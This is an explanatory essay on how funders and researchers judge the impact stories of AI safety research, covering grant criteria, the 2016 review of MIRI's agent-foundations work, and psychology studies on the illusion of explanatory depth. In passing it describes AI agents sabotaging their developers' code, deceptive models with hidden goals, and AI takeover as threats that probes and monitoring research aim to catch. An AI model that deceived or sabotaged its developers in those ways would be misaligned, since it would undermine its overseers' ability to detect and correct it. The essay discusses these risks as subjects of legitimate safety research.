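# How to judge AI safety research whose impact is hard to explain simply

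## What an impact story is and who asks for one

AI safety research is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Many of the people who do or fund it worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. When FAR AI, a research nonprofit, interviewed 17 AI safety experts for its project *Big Picture AI Safety*, some described existential catastrophe as a takeover by AI systems and others as permanent damage to society.

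Nobody can directly measure whether a project has lowered a risk of this kind. The catastrophe would happen at most once, and if it never happens, there will be no record of which research made the difference. A funder therefore has to rely on reasoning about how the research would help. A good deal of money depends on that reasoning. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from the training programme MATS advertising placements with the funder.

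An impact story is an account of how research would lower existential risk. People in the field more often call it a theory of change or a theory of impact. It may cover a single project or a research agenda, which is a connected set of questions and methods that a group pursues over several years. Each causal route from the research to lower risk is a pathway. One story may contain several pathways, and one could work even if another failed. For instance, research on the inner workings of neural networks might help a developer catch a deceptive model before release, and it might also give regulators a test that they could write into law.

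Some effects are also easier to trace than others. A direct effect works through a short, traceable chain of causes, as when a new technique removes a known failure. A diffuse effect works through a background condition that makes many outcomes more or less likely. The usual example is safety culture. A company whose engineers feel free to report problems will probably have fewer accidents, though nobody could say in advance which accidents it will avoid.

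### Two example stories

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 areas of technical safety research that the funder wished to support. One was activation monitoring, in which researchers train probes, small classifiers that read the signals inside a neural network while it runs. An impact story for such a project could go as follows.

An AI agent with goals its developers never intended could take a harmful action that looks innocent in its written output. The project builds probes that detect such actions from the agent's internal activity. A developer that runs the probes can halt the agent before it does serious damage, which prevents one way of losing control of it.

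The second example comes from AI governance, the study of the laws, company policies and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for that field, which closed in January 2026, listed an AI incident tracking database as an example of work a grant could fund. The impact story for such a database could be the same length.

Companies have little reason to publicise their AI systems' failures, so each developer may have to discover the same dangerous fault alone. The project collects reports of failures in a public database, and regulators and journalists come to rely on it. Their attention pushes companies to fix recurring faults before they release stronger systems, so a fault that might have led to catastrophe is more likely to be found while it is still minor.

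A researcher can test the middle sentence of the probe story in a laboratory by training a model to misbehave, then counting how often the probe catches the misbehaviour and how often it raises a false alarm. The database story has no sentence that can be tested this way, because it depends on decisions by people the project does not control. Somebody has to submit the reports, regulators have to read them, and companies have to care. A story whose main steps are changes in what people, organisations or governments believe and do is a social theory of impact.

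The contrast is one of degree. The technical story also has a social step, easy to miss in its last sentence, because a probe lowers risk only if a developer runs it. Some projects fall between the two. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, describes a grant to the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, who apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI. Much of their work is modelling, for instance of what changes when designers can make an AI system forget. But the stated aim is to give policymakers and developers tools for governing AI behaviour, and the tools help only if those people use them.

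### Who asks, and in what words

*Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), puts theory of change first among the factors on which the fund's grantmakers broadly agree. The grantmakers write that they are most excited about applicants with "a concrete vision" of how their work can contribute to a safe transition to advanced AI or otherwise reduce the risk. They will still fund a project with a vaguer case for impact or a less direct theory of change if they believe it is sufficiently positive. One fund manager investigates the application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers then add their own scores. The grant passes if the average exceeds a threshold, which the fund puts between 2.5 and 3. A manager who finds the impact story vague can still give a high score for other reasons, such as the applicant's record or what the fund would learn from the attempt.

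ARM Fund's own example is a series of explainer videos on AI safety by Robert Miles. Its team first supported the videos through an older fund, when other funders doubted the value of technical communication outside papers and long blog posts. The team did this partly to find out whether the approach could work. ARM Fund now considers this one of its better grants and cites an audience of hundreds of thousands of people. That figure is evidence of reach, but it is still as hard to show whether the videos lowered existential risk as it was before the grant.

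The fund also recognises that being open to vague cases is risky, so it tries to screen out work that lends itself to safetywashing, which means presenting work as safety research when it does little for safety.

Coefficient Giving's written criteria were more demanding. Its governance call listed theory of change first among six criteria and divided it into two questions: whether the project has "a plausible strategy" for reducing the likelihood or severity of global catastrophic risks from transformative AI, and whether that strategy justifies the particular activities in the budget. The second question is harder to satisfy, because an applicant may have a sound story about why incident reporting matters and still fail to show that it justifies a conference on the subject.

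Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which the funder suggested should take no more than an hour. At that stage, its staff focused on theory of change, track record and strategic judgement. The impact story therefore counted most when applicants had the least space to explain it. However, the funder described its assessment as holistic, and it expected training and mentorship programmes to have only one of two things: a solid record of impactful work or a compelling case that the project would reduce catastrophic risk.

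In its 2025 technical call, by contrast, Open Philanthropy provided part of the impact story itself. It described two concerns, controlling AI agents near human level and finding safety techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems, and derived its research areas from them. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder warned that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its motivations. A researcher working on a listed area such as probes could take most of an impact story from the call, while one with an unlisted agenda had to supply all of it. The funder gave priority to proposals within its list, though it said the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew and did not claim to rank the most important ones. It also set a high bar for three of the listed areas, including conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely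 new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

Public funding has a different emphasis. The Alignment Project is an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for proposals: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capacity of the team. The impact story falls under actionability. Proposals should "outline pathways for impact", including how the researchers will disseminate their findings, share them with stakeholders or see them applied in practice. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that applicants had to pass all five criteria, that non-technical proposals were welcome, and that the institute had no preference between immediate and longer-term impact.

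The institute received more than 800 applications for the first round and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants "sharpen their theory of change", plans and budgets before expert reviewers chose 60. Some of the final stories were therefore partly the funder's work, so their clarity is weaker evidence about the applicants than if they had written alone. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the round awarded over £27 million, and the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

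Smaller funders use much the same language. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems and people, asks applicants in its *Proposal Writing Guidelines* to make their path to impact clear. It reports that otherwise well-written proposals commonly fail because reviewers cannot see why the project would matter to society. Such a failure might mean that the project does not matter, that the applicant explained it badly, or that the reviewers lacked the background to follow it, and each problem has a different remedy.

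Researchers are asked for an impact story before they apply for any grant. MATS, which pairs new researchers with established mentors for about three months, published a marking scheme for its summer 2024 cohort in *Research Plan* (2024). Out of 100 points, 20 went to the threat model (a description of how an AI catastrophe might come about), 40 to the theory of change, and 40 to planned activities and outputs. To earn the theory of change points, participants had to explain a reasonable mechanism by which their research would affect the threat, name the assumptions it depended on, and consider how the project might fail or do harm. The plan was two to five pages long and opened with a project description of at most 120 characters.

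MATS modelled the exercise on its idea of an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker in the field. It told participants that they should learn to explain their research in a way that "appeals to funders", and also that they should examine their own projects critically. These purposes can conflict, because admitting a serious doubt may put funders off, although the marking scheme did reward candour about uncertainties. The mentor's judgement remained the main basis for deciding who could stay on. MATS's page for its summer 2026 programme, which had places for 120 fellows, still describes a research plan midway through as the tradition.

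These bodies use similar words for different requirements. Coefficient Giving wanted the story to end in a lower risk of global catastrophe. An applicant could do much to satisfy the Alignment Project by naming the people who would use the findings. MATS wanted a specific catastrophe at the start and a mechanism connecting the research to it. An applicant who proposed a probe and had a developer ready to test it might do well under the Alignment Project's criteria but lose marks at MATS for not saying which catastrophe the probe would prevent.

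### How a survey of the field records each agenda's purpose

Descriptions of the field also attach a story to each agenda. The firm Arb Research compiles an annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, and the 2025 edition organises some 800 links into short entries. A typical entry summarises the agenda, gives its theory of change and general approach, names some researchers and estimates how many people work on it. Many entries also state a "target case", which is the level of pessimism about AI that the work is designed for.

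What is written under "theory of change" varies a great deal. The entry *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, gives a causal chain: find better methods of supervision, track whether they fail as models improve, then use that knowledge to keep stronger systems aligned. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives a shorter chain, in which applying interpretability skills to concrete problems leads to monitoring and control tools, and these have an immediate and measurable effect on problems such as hidden goals. For the study of strange model behaviour, the stated hope is only that odd cases will be key to a theory of how language models think, much as studying aphasia helped cognitive science.

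Other entries contain no causal path. The theory of change under *Inoculation prompting* (2025), a method that prompts mild misbehaviour during training so that it does not spread, is a list of assumptions, such as that progress will be smooth and that deception is hard for a model to learn. Almost the same wording appears under *Inference-time* (2025), a technique that steers a model while it runs, and in the general theory of change for iterative alignment, the everyday work of adjusting models after their initial training. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, with funding from most of the industry. Companies have commercial reasons to do this work, which may explain why it attracts staff and funding without a distinctive impact story.

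The review does not establish that nearly every agenda has a story that fits in a paragraph. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the topics. They left out policy and strategy, where social theories of impact are most common, and they say they tried to include early-stage, "illegible" work but mostly failed. Work is legible when a given audience, such as funders or policymakers, can understand and check it.

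### A complaint from inside the field

Some experts think that people in AI safety typically spend too much time thinking about theories of impact. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire. "A handful" objected to the project's aim because they thought the field already gave such questions too much time. The interviewer lists this objection among the project's limitations, without giving an exact count or explaining why the respondents held this view, and did not claim a representative sample. The interviews therefore show that some people who take existential risk seriously have this complaint, but they provide little evidence of how common or well founded it is.

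The interviewer also asked the experts to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what it had done. They talked most about technical solutions, spreading a safety mindset through AI research, sensible regulation and a fundamental science of AI. Spreading a safety mindset has diffuse effects almost by definition, and fundamental science often does too. If these experts are right about what might avert a catastrophe, some of the most valuable work will be among the hardest to describe as a short causal chain.

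One open question is whether funders and training programmes should require a short account of impact. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two AI safety researchers, have objected that simple stories overlook factors that contribute to a catastrophe without leading directly to it. A second question is how much of researchers' time the requirement takes, and how many good projects it keeps from being funded or even proposed. Public science agencies that made impact statements compulsory provide some evidence on this. A third is how to weigh a social theory of impact, whose main steps are other people's decisions, when a persuasive story is easy to write whether or not it is true.

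## Short, simple or understandable: what is being demanded

Duncan Sabien works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, Sabien wrote that the institute wants to avoid focusing only on "clearly legible short chains" of cause and effect. A commenter asked in reply which past projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and how it had divided its budget among them. A project might have good answers to these questions or none, whether its impact story is long and complicated or very short.

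People who ask for a simple account of impact may want any of five things: few causal steps between the research and lower risk, few pathways, little background knowledge on the listener's part, claims precise enough to check, or just reasons put into words. Each of the invented examples below fails one demand and meets the other four, so meeting one demand doesn't guarantee meeting any other.

An incident database might work through a long chain of events. A company reports a fault, a journalist writes about it, readers complain, a member of parliament calls for an inquiry, the inquiry recommends a rule, a regulator adopts it, and other companies repair the same fault. This is a single pathway that a newcomer can follow, and an observer could check whether each event had happened. But it has too many steps for a funder who wants a short chain.

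Suppose instead that the case for a textbook on AI safety lists twenty groups of readers, from students to auditors, and one thing that each group will do differently after reading the book. Each of these routes to impact is short and plain, and a survey could test it, but listing all twenty makes the explanation long.

A cryptographer might find that the security proof for a company's encryption relies on a false lemma, and the company might then replace the encryption before anyone steals its most dangerous model. This story has one pathway and few steps. Other cryptographers can check the error, but a listener without their training has to trust them.

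Almost anyone can follow the claim that a workshop will make engineers more careful and that careful engineers cause fewer disasters. But the claim is too vague to check, because nobody has said how much more careful the engineers will be or how anyone could tell.

Finally, suppose an experienced tester tells a company to examine its new AI agent's shutdown procedure before anything else, but can't say why. If the tester is right, the company finds a fault and repairs it within the week. The path from advice to impact is short, and anyone can see whether the advice was good. Only the reasons are missing, and a funder might still back the tester based on past record rather than an explanation.

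The word "legible" covers two of these demands, little background and checkable claims, so people can easily confuse them. The remedies also differ. Better writing can supply missing background, but it cannot remove a step the result depends on, and leaving that step out only makes the story look shorter.

### Understandable to whom

How much background an explanation needs depends on its audience. Suppose a team reports that its probe detected 95 of 100 attempts by an AI agent to sabotage its developer's code.

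A newcomer will first want to know why a company should expect its own software to sabotage it. A generalist grantmaker, who funds many kinds of AI safety work, already knows that but may be unable to tell whether the test was hard, and will probably ask an adviser or look at the team's past work. A specialist needs almost no explanation of the impact and will go straight to how the team produced the sabotage, since a model trained to misbehave on cue may be easier to catch than one that learned to misbehave unprompted. A policymaker can ignore most of this, but needs to know who would have to run the probe, what it would cost and what an inspector could ask to see. The specialist may not know these things, so simplifying the specialist's account would not produce the one the policymaker needs.

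Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, focuses on company leaders and policymakers because they decide whether to release an AI system. Dai assumes they are unlikely to allow a release while a problem they understand is unsolved. Solving such a problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on problems they do not understand and would not delay a release for. Dai concludes that work on well-understood problems may do little to lower existential risk, or may even raise it, and that making an obscure problem understandable is "almost as good as solving it". If so, a funder who rejects a project because its problem is obscure may be rejecting the most useful kind of work.

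One commenter doubted that leaders show this restraint. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The commenter also suggested that the problems people understand may tend to be the ones that matter, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers into fruitless work. Dai's case against working on well-understood problems depends on leaders holding back, but the post offers no evidence that they would. The narrower point that obscure problems are easy to neglect doesn't depend on that assumption.

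### A hard case: the mathematics of idealised agents

MIRI says that from 2013 it focused on agent foundations. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. MIRI's researchers wanted to describe mathematically how an ideal agent would reason and decide, ignoring how much computing power it would need. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* called part of this work "highly reliable agent designs", meaning designs for agents that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers".

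One problem MIRI studied was logical uncertainty. Suppose a computer has to bet on whether some extremely distant digit of pi is a 7. The definition of pi settles the answer, and standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so the probability should be 0 or 1. A computer without time to calculate the digit needs a probability closer to one in ten, and rules for revising it as it works. MIRI also studied how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, and how it could reason reliably about a more powerful agent without simulating it.

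It is not obvious how this research would prevent a catastrophe. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, tried in 2017 to write down the best case for the research. The argument is that some advanced systems will become so capable that people can no longer intervene. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should start by finding that description. Dewey compared this to basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

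Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called this a decent summary but amended one premise. He claimed that some early design choices look small but later make a system extremely hard to align with its operators' intentions. He compared them to the early 1970s decision to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Soares also denied that each mathematical problem corresponded to a particular failure. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with logical uncertainty, so MIRI expected understanding it to help with many failures at once.

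### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate and in 2016 arranged an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy, four of them about logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had asked it to give some preference to work by newer staff.

Two of the funder's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One paper had only one outside reviewer because people with the right background were hard to find. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential and not yet written up, so Dewey and Christiano assessed it from a presentation. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand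 the agenda and its relevance to safety. The review ended with a day-long meeting.

The reviewers generally thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, whose reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support, but called this judgement "particularly tentative".

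MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, even if it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are only weak evidence against the research, because good work would have received them too. But then a funder also cannot tell good work of this kind from bad by asking experts to read the papers.

In its reply, MIRI (2016) accepted many of the criticisms as reasonable, but pointed out that two papers the reviewers had thought unimportant led directly to logical induction, which it considered more significant. MIRI wrote that the reviewers might have missed the papers' importance because its exposition was weak, or because the importance was inherently hard to assess from the papers alone. Clearer writing would help with the first problem, but the second calls for a different kind of review.

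Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 for one year. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Much of its reasoning had little to do with whether the mathematics would work. It credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values, and expected the grant to increase the number and variety of people working on AI risk. It also doubted its own assessment, since Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. To renew the grant after two years, it expected to need a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the research, good results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

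### Dewey's doubts and a second grant

Dewey's written doubts went further than the published summary of the review. Dewey had found no case where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. The best-known example, AIXI, describes an agent with unlimited computing power. Dewey could report only that two accomplished researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. Few AI researchers had come to advocate MIRI's approach. Dewey also thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

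Dewey estimated that MIRI's line of work, if it matured and little other alignment research took place, had roughly a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers to build aligned systems. Allowing for other research reduced the estimate to about 10%. At those odds, Dewey was still keen to fund some of the work, because few others would pay for it and because thoughtful people at MIRI were much more optimistic, but was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to expand.

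The lack of advocates is harder to interpret than the lack of applications. Dewey believed that MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, so a small following could not prove that the work was poor. Dewey thought poor communication was unlikely to explain the response to the rest of the agenda, because the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and admired some of them. One commenter pointed out that all four advisers either had a machine learning background or favoured alignment approaches based on machine learning, and might share a blind spot. Machine learning specialists may have only a general knowledge of mathematical logic.

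The funder partly changed its mind later that year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. The funder had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

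Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of its advisers' opinions on balance, but the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become more robust. The explanation of how the research would have an impact was as long and technical as before, but the funder had found a reader qualified to judge the mathematics who thought it excellent. In 2019, it added $2.65 million over two years, and saw the basic arguments for and against much as it had before.

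### What became of the work

MIRI later lost confidence in the agenda. MIRI (2024) reported that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research when it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. In June 2024, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave to continue as independent researchers. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, because AI was advancing quickly. By then, MIRI was focused on persuading governments and the public to halt frontier AI development.

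This was a judgement about timing, and it does not show that the theory was irrelevant. One reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter objected that a pause is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, and that this research was an obvious way to use it. The team's prospects were still poor. Abram Demski, one of its members, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for over a month, and he opened an account for small donations.

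Sabien, speaking personally, calls the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credits it with ideas that became foundational to discussions of agency in AI. That may well be true, but it describes influence on other researchers, and Sabien does not say how that influence made any AI system safer.

Other groups have kept the field going. Arb Research counted ten outputs in agent foundations in the year to November 2025. Dovetail (2025), a research group co-led by Alex Altair, announced a grant from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British public funder. It was still recruiting mathematicians with the agency's money in April 2026, according to a notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026). One of the fellows' projects listed in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* takes a theorem that general agents must contain a model of their world and extends it to cases where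 the agent sees only part of that world.

### From theory to engineers' keyboards

*How theory can help AI safety*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, argues that people struggle to see the use of theory because they try to link it directly to current practice. It is very hard to work out how papers on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, would change the code that programmers at OpenAI write. Dovetail accepts that researchers in the field need at least some full explanations of how their work could eventually be applied. But it says these explanations mostly do not guide the daily work, and that theory can help in less direct ways.

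Newton's mechanics let people calculate the path of a cannonball, but Dovetail does not expect agent foundations to be useful in that way. Theory can also reveal that something is possible. Einstein's equation E = mc² implied that matter holds enormous energy, and physicists only later understood how to release it. Theory can also show that a project is hopeless, as chaos theory does for forecasting the weather a month ahead.

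Dovetail mostly hopes for results about how a type of system behaves in general. A programmer who learns that a method's running time grows with the cube of the amount of data will often look for a faster one without calculating how many seconds the first would take. Similarly, a theorem might show that a certain kind of training has some chance of producing corrigible agents, which accept correction from people. Later work could put a lower bound on that chance, and then turn the result into advice about writing the training code.

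That example still ends in practical work by programmers, several steps later. Dovetail's argument is a good reply to someone who rejects theory because it has no immediate use. It is weaker against someone who wants to know whether this particular theory will ever be useful, because all its historical examples are theories that succeeded.

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) wrote that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to the research, because powerful agents do not exist yet and current AI models do not display the phenomenon in question. An anonymous critic argued in a comment that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people remember the exceptions. The critic added that humans and current models both behave somewhat like agents, so there is little reason to trust a theory about future machines if it does not help explain either.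 Another commenter replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that Turing machines and information theory came from this kind of thinking. The critic responded that those ideas lasted because people went on to test them against reality.

The critic has the stronger argument in this exchange, and some of Altair's aims suggest why. One question in *My research agenda in agent foundations* is how to tell whether a machine learning system is, or contains, an agent. An answer could help with safety evaluations, and researchers could test any proposed answer on the models they already have.

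### Which demands the agenda met

How agent foundations research as a whole could make AI safer can be explained in a few steps. Arb Research's version, quoted in the 2026 discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, has three: understand agents and what it means for them to be aligned, find out which designs are impossible and which conditions are necessary, and use that knowledge to design systems that stay safe. The impact of a single paper is harder to explain. MIRI could trace two of its papers to logical induction, but it had no comparably clear route from logical induction to a safer AI system. A funder deciding whether to pay for one more researcher would be paying for individual papers.

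The agenda also met the demand for few pathways. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent design") distinguishes the hope that clearer concepts will help developers foresee and fix problems from the hope that an exact theory will let them build an agent they understand. Dovetail adds a third, social pathway, in which theorems about the risk persuade sceptical engineers and support regulation.

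Dovetail's research failed to meet the demand for little background. The leader of its training programmes reports in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that one group of newcomers spent most of three months getting up to speed, and that much the same happened with the next. Dovetail also does not write for a general audience. In *About this wiki*, Altair describes its readers as people who already know the field of AI risk, and says it does not try to persuade.

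MIRI did put its reasons into words. Open Philanthropy's staff spent more than 100 hours on conversations and drafts trying to state the case in more detail. The longer versions didn't capture MIRI's views very well or persuade Open Philanthropy, so Dewey went back to the simple version.

The agenda partly met the demand for checkable claims. Mathematicians can check a proof completely, but a correct proof does not show that a real AI system will resemble the agent in the theorem. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* concedes that its problems have no well-defined success criteria, because finding the right definitions is part of the task. Even so, Dewey said the evidence most likely to raise the 10% estimate would be somebody using a complete mathematical description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it.

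## The argument for requiring a short account

The case for making researchers explain how their work would lower existential risk has four premises.

1. Most research does not lower existential risk by default.
2. A researcher who cannot say how a project would lower the risk probably has no good pathway.
3. Other people can criticise only the reasoning that a researcher states.
4. Writing the pathway down exposes gaps in it and leads to better choices of project.

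Therefore, funders and research organisations should require a short account of impact.

A short account here means a few hundred words that a generalist grantmaker could follow. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the account's benefits outweigh the time and distraction involved.

### Does safety research help by default?

Soares reviewed a series of research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) and concluded that the field was mostly not working on the problem he considered central. He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point suddenly extend to many new domains, but that whatever had kept the system aligned would not. He called this the sharp left turn and asked whether each plan would help a developer get through it.

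One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that developers could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knew how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, so the plan assumed the hard part was already solved. Another plan, from the researcher Eric Drexler, was to divide AI into narrow services. Soares expected that these services would either be too weak to matter or include one general enough to raise the same problem again. By contrast, he thought John Wentworth's work on whether very different minds would form similar concepts was aimed at the right problem, though he doubted it would succeed.

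If Soares was right, able people who cared about the risk were doing work that would not help when it mattered most. But his criticism depends on the sharp left turn, an objection he attributed to imaginary versions of two other researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who thought him overconfident. If abilities grow more gradually, some of the plans he rejected may work. He also held plans to a higher standard than the first premise requires. A plan can lower the risk without solving the hardest problem, and Soares wrote that better tools for understanding neural networks would help even if they did not solve it.

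Most safety research arguably does help by default, at least a little. Suppose a researcher spends a week working out what would happen if a programmer got a plus or minus sign wrong and trained a system to seek the opposite of what its developers wanted. Developers are then slightly better prepared than if nobody had thought about it. But the same week could have gone to another project, and some safety research makes AI systems more capable as a side effect. So a funder can't assume that a project lowers the risk by more than the work it displaces, and the argument needs only this weaker premise.

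### When a researcher has no answer

*A lot of EA-orientated research doesn’t seem sufficiently focused on impact* is an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. It makes a blunt version of the second premise, that researchers who can't explain why someone would read their work and act differently "probably shouldn't be doing it".

The essay starts from the premise that researchers seldom learn whether a paper changed anything. They can therefore easily persuade themselves that the work they enjoy is also the work that matters, especially when their colleagues admire clever and complicated ideas. Most research helps only if important people read it, understand it and change their plans. A result in some obscure form of decision theory might have implications for a government, but it has very little value if nobody there will ever see it.

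The essay also lists replies in favour of fundamental research. Some fields may be too immature to offer recommendations, and some basic questions may be more neglected than practical ones. Someone who studies an obscure topic may become the expert officials call when it becomes mainstream. A researcher could meet the requirement by giving any of these replies as a two-sentence account of impact.

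Readers complained that the essay named no examples, an omission meant to avoid antagonising anyone. Its most concrete evidence was that after ChatGPT launched, policymakers had few, if any, AI governance proposals they could adopt unchanged. A commenter who works in AI governance rejected this evidence, arguing that law and policy involve too many factors for anyone to write a workable proposal in advance. The commenter had also found that almost no decision-makers read academic research, which supports the essay's claim that researchers neglect communication. None of this shows how many projects lack a good pathway.

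It is also unclear how much a funder can infer when a researcher has no answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 projects apply for funding and 20 of them have a good pathway to impact. Researchers on 15 of those 20 can explain the pathway, and researchers on 40 of the other 80 can tell a plausible story anyway. That leaves 45 projects without an account, of which 5 are good. A missing account lowers the chance that a project is good from 20% to about 11%, so it is useful evidence. But a funder who rejected all 45 would lose a quarter of the good projects.

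Now suppose the field is highly technical and only 8 of the 20 good projects can be explained to the funder. Then 52 projects lack an account, and 12 of those (23%) are good. A missing account is now slight evidence in a project's favour, because good projects lack one more often than bad projects do.

The second premise is therefore true only where good projects are easier to explain than bad ones. That is likely for an incident database but doubtful for the mathematics of idealised agents. A researcher who can't explain the pathway to impact even to a specialist in the same field is in a worse position, because the listener's lack of background can't account for the failure.

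### Criticism needs a target

Soares could criticize particular steps in other people's plans because they had described them. One plan, called eliciting latent knowledge, was to train a second system to report what an AI system knows, so that developers could catch the AI as soon as it began to consider deceiving them. Soares objected that an advanced AI might gain new abilities from somewhere other than its training, much as people gained modern technology through culture rather than genes, and that the second system might then stop understanding it. Supporters of the plan could answer this objection or change the plan to meet it. If they had said only that they were studying what AI systems know, Soares would have had no step to object to.

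The example also shows how criticism of short accounts can go wrong. Soares wrote his criticisms as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he was "probably misunderstanding the various proposals in important ways". Short accounts make such misunderstandings more likely, because critics may raise objections to the summary that the full plan answers. More detail doesn't always help. One researcher who worked on eliciting latent knowledge thought Soares's own arguments for why alignment is hard were too vague to engage with, and accepted that Soares might reasonably think the same about the plan.

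The word "only" makes the third premise too strong. A reviewer can find a weak control group or an error in a proof without knowing what the research is for. But outsiders can't examine an unstated assumption about how a correct result would make anyone safer, which is the assumption that matters most to a funder concerned with existential risk.

One reason to require a short account of a project's impact, rather than just encourage one, is that researchers won't always volunteer it. An organisation that has already raised money and hired a team may prefer not to find out that its plan is unsound, and an employee who asks whether the plan is sound may put colleagues' jobs at risk.

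### Experiments on explanation

The fourth premise makes two claims, that writing exposes gaps and that people then choose better. Psychologists have tested something close to both.

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overestimate how well they understand how things work, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a seven-point scale and then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these items, answered a question testing their understanding of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such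 as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

The effect extends to things people have not explained. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson had participants explain six devices and then rate their understanding of those six and six others. Ratings fell even further for the devices they had not explained, and in a second experiment the drop partly lasted for a week. Regression to the mean, a rival explanation Wilson mentions, would not normally lower a whole group's average, because it moves unusually high and low ratings towards that average when people repeat them.

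Part of the illusion may come from confusing what something does with how it works. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Students who saw a picture of each whole device gave an average rating of 5.37 out of 7, while those who saw its parts gave 4.22. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found that people judged their understanding more accurately when told to consider physical processes. An impact story can cause the same confusion. "This research will help developers detect deception" describes what the research is for, but its author may feel that it also explains how the research would work.

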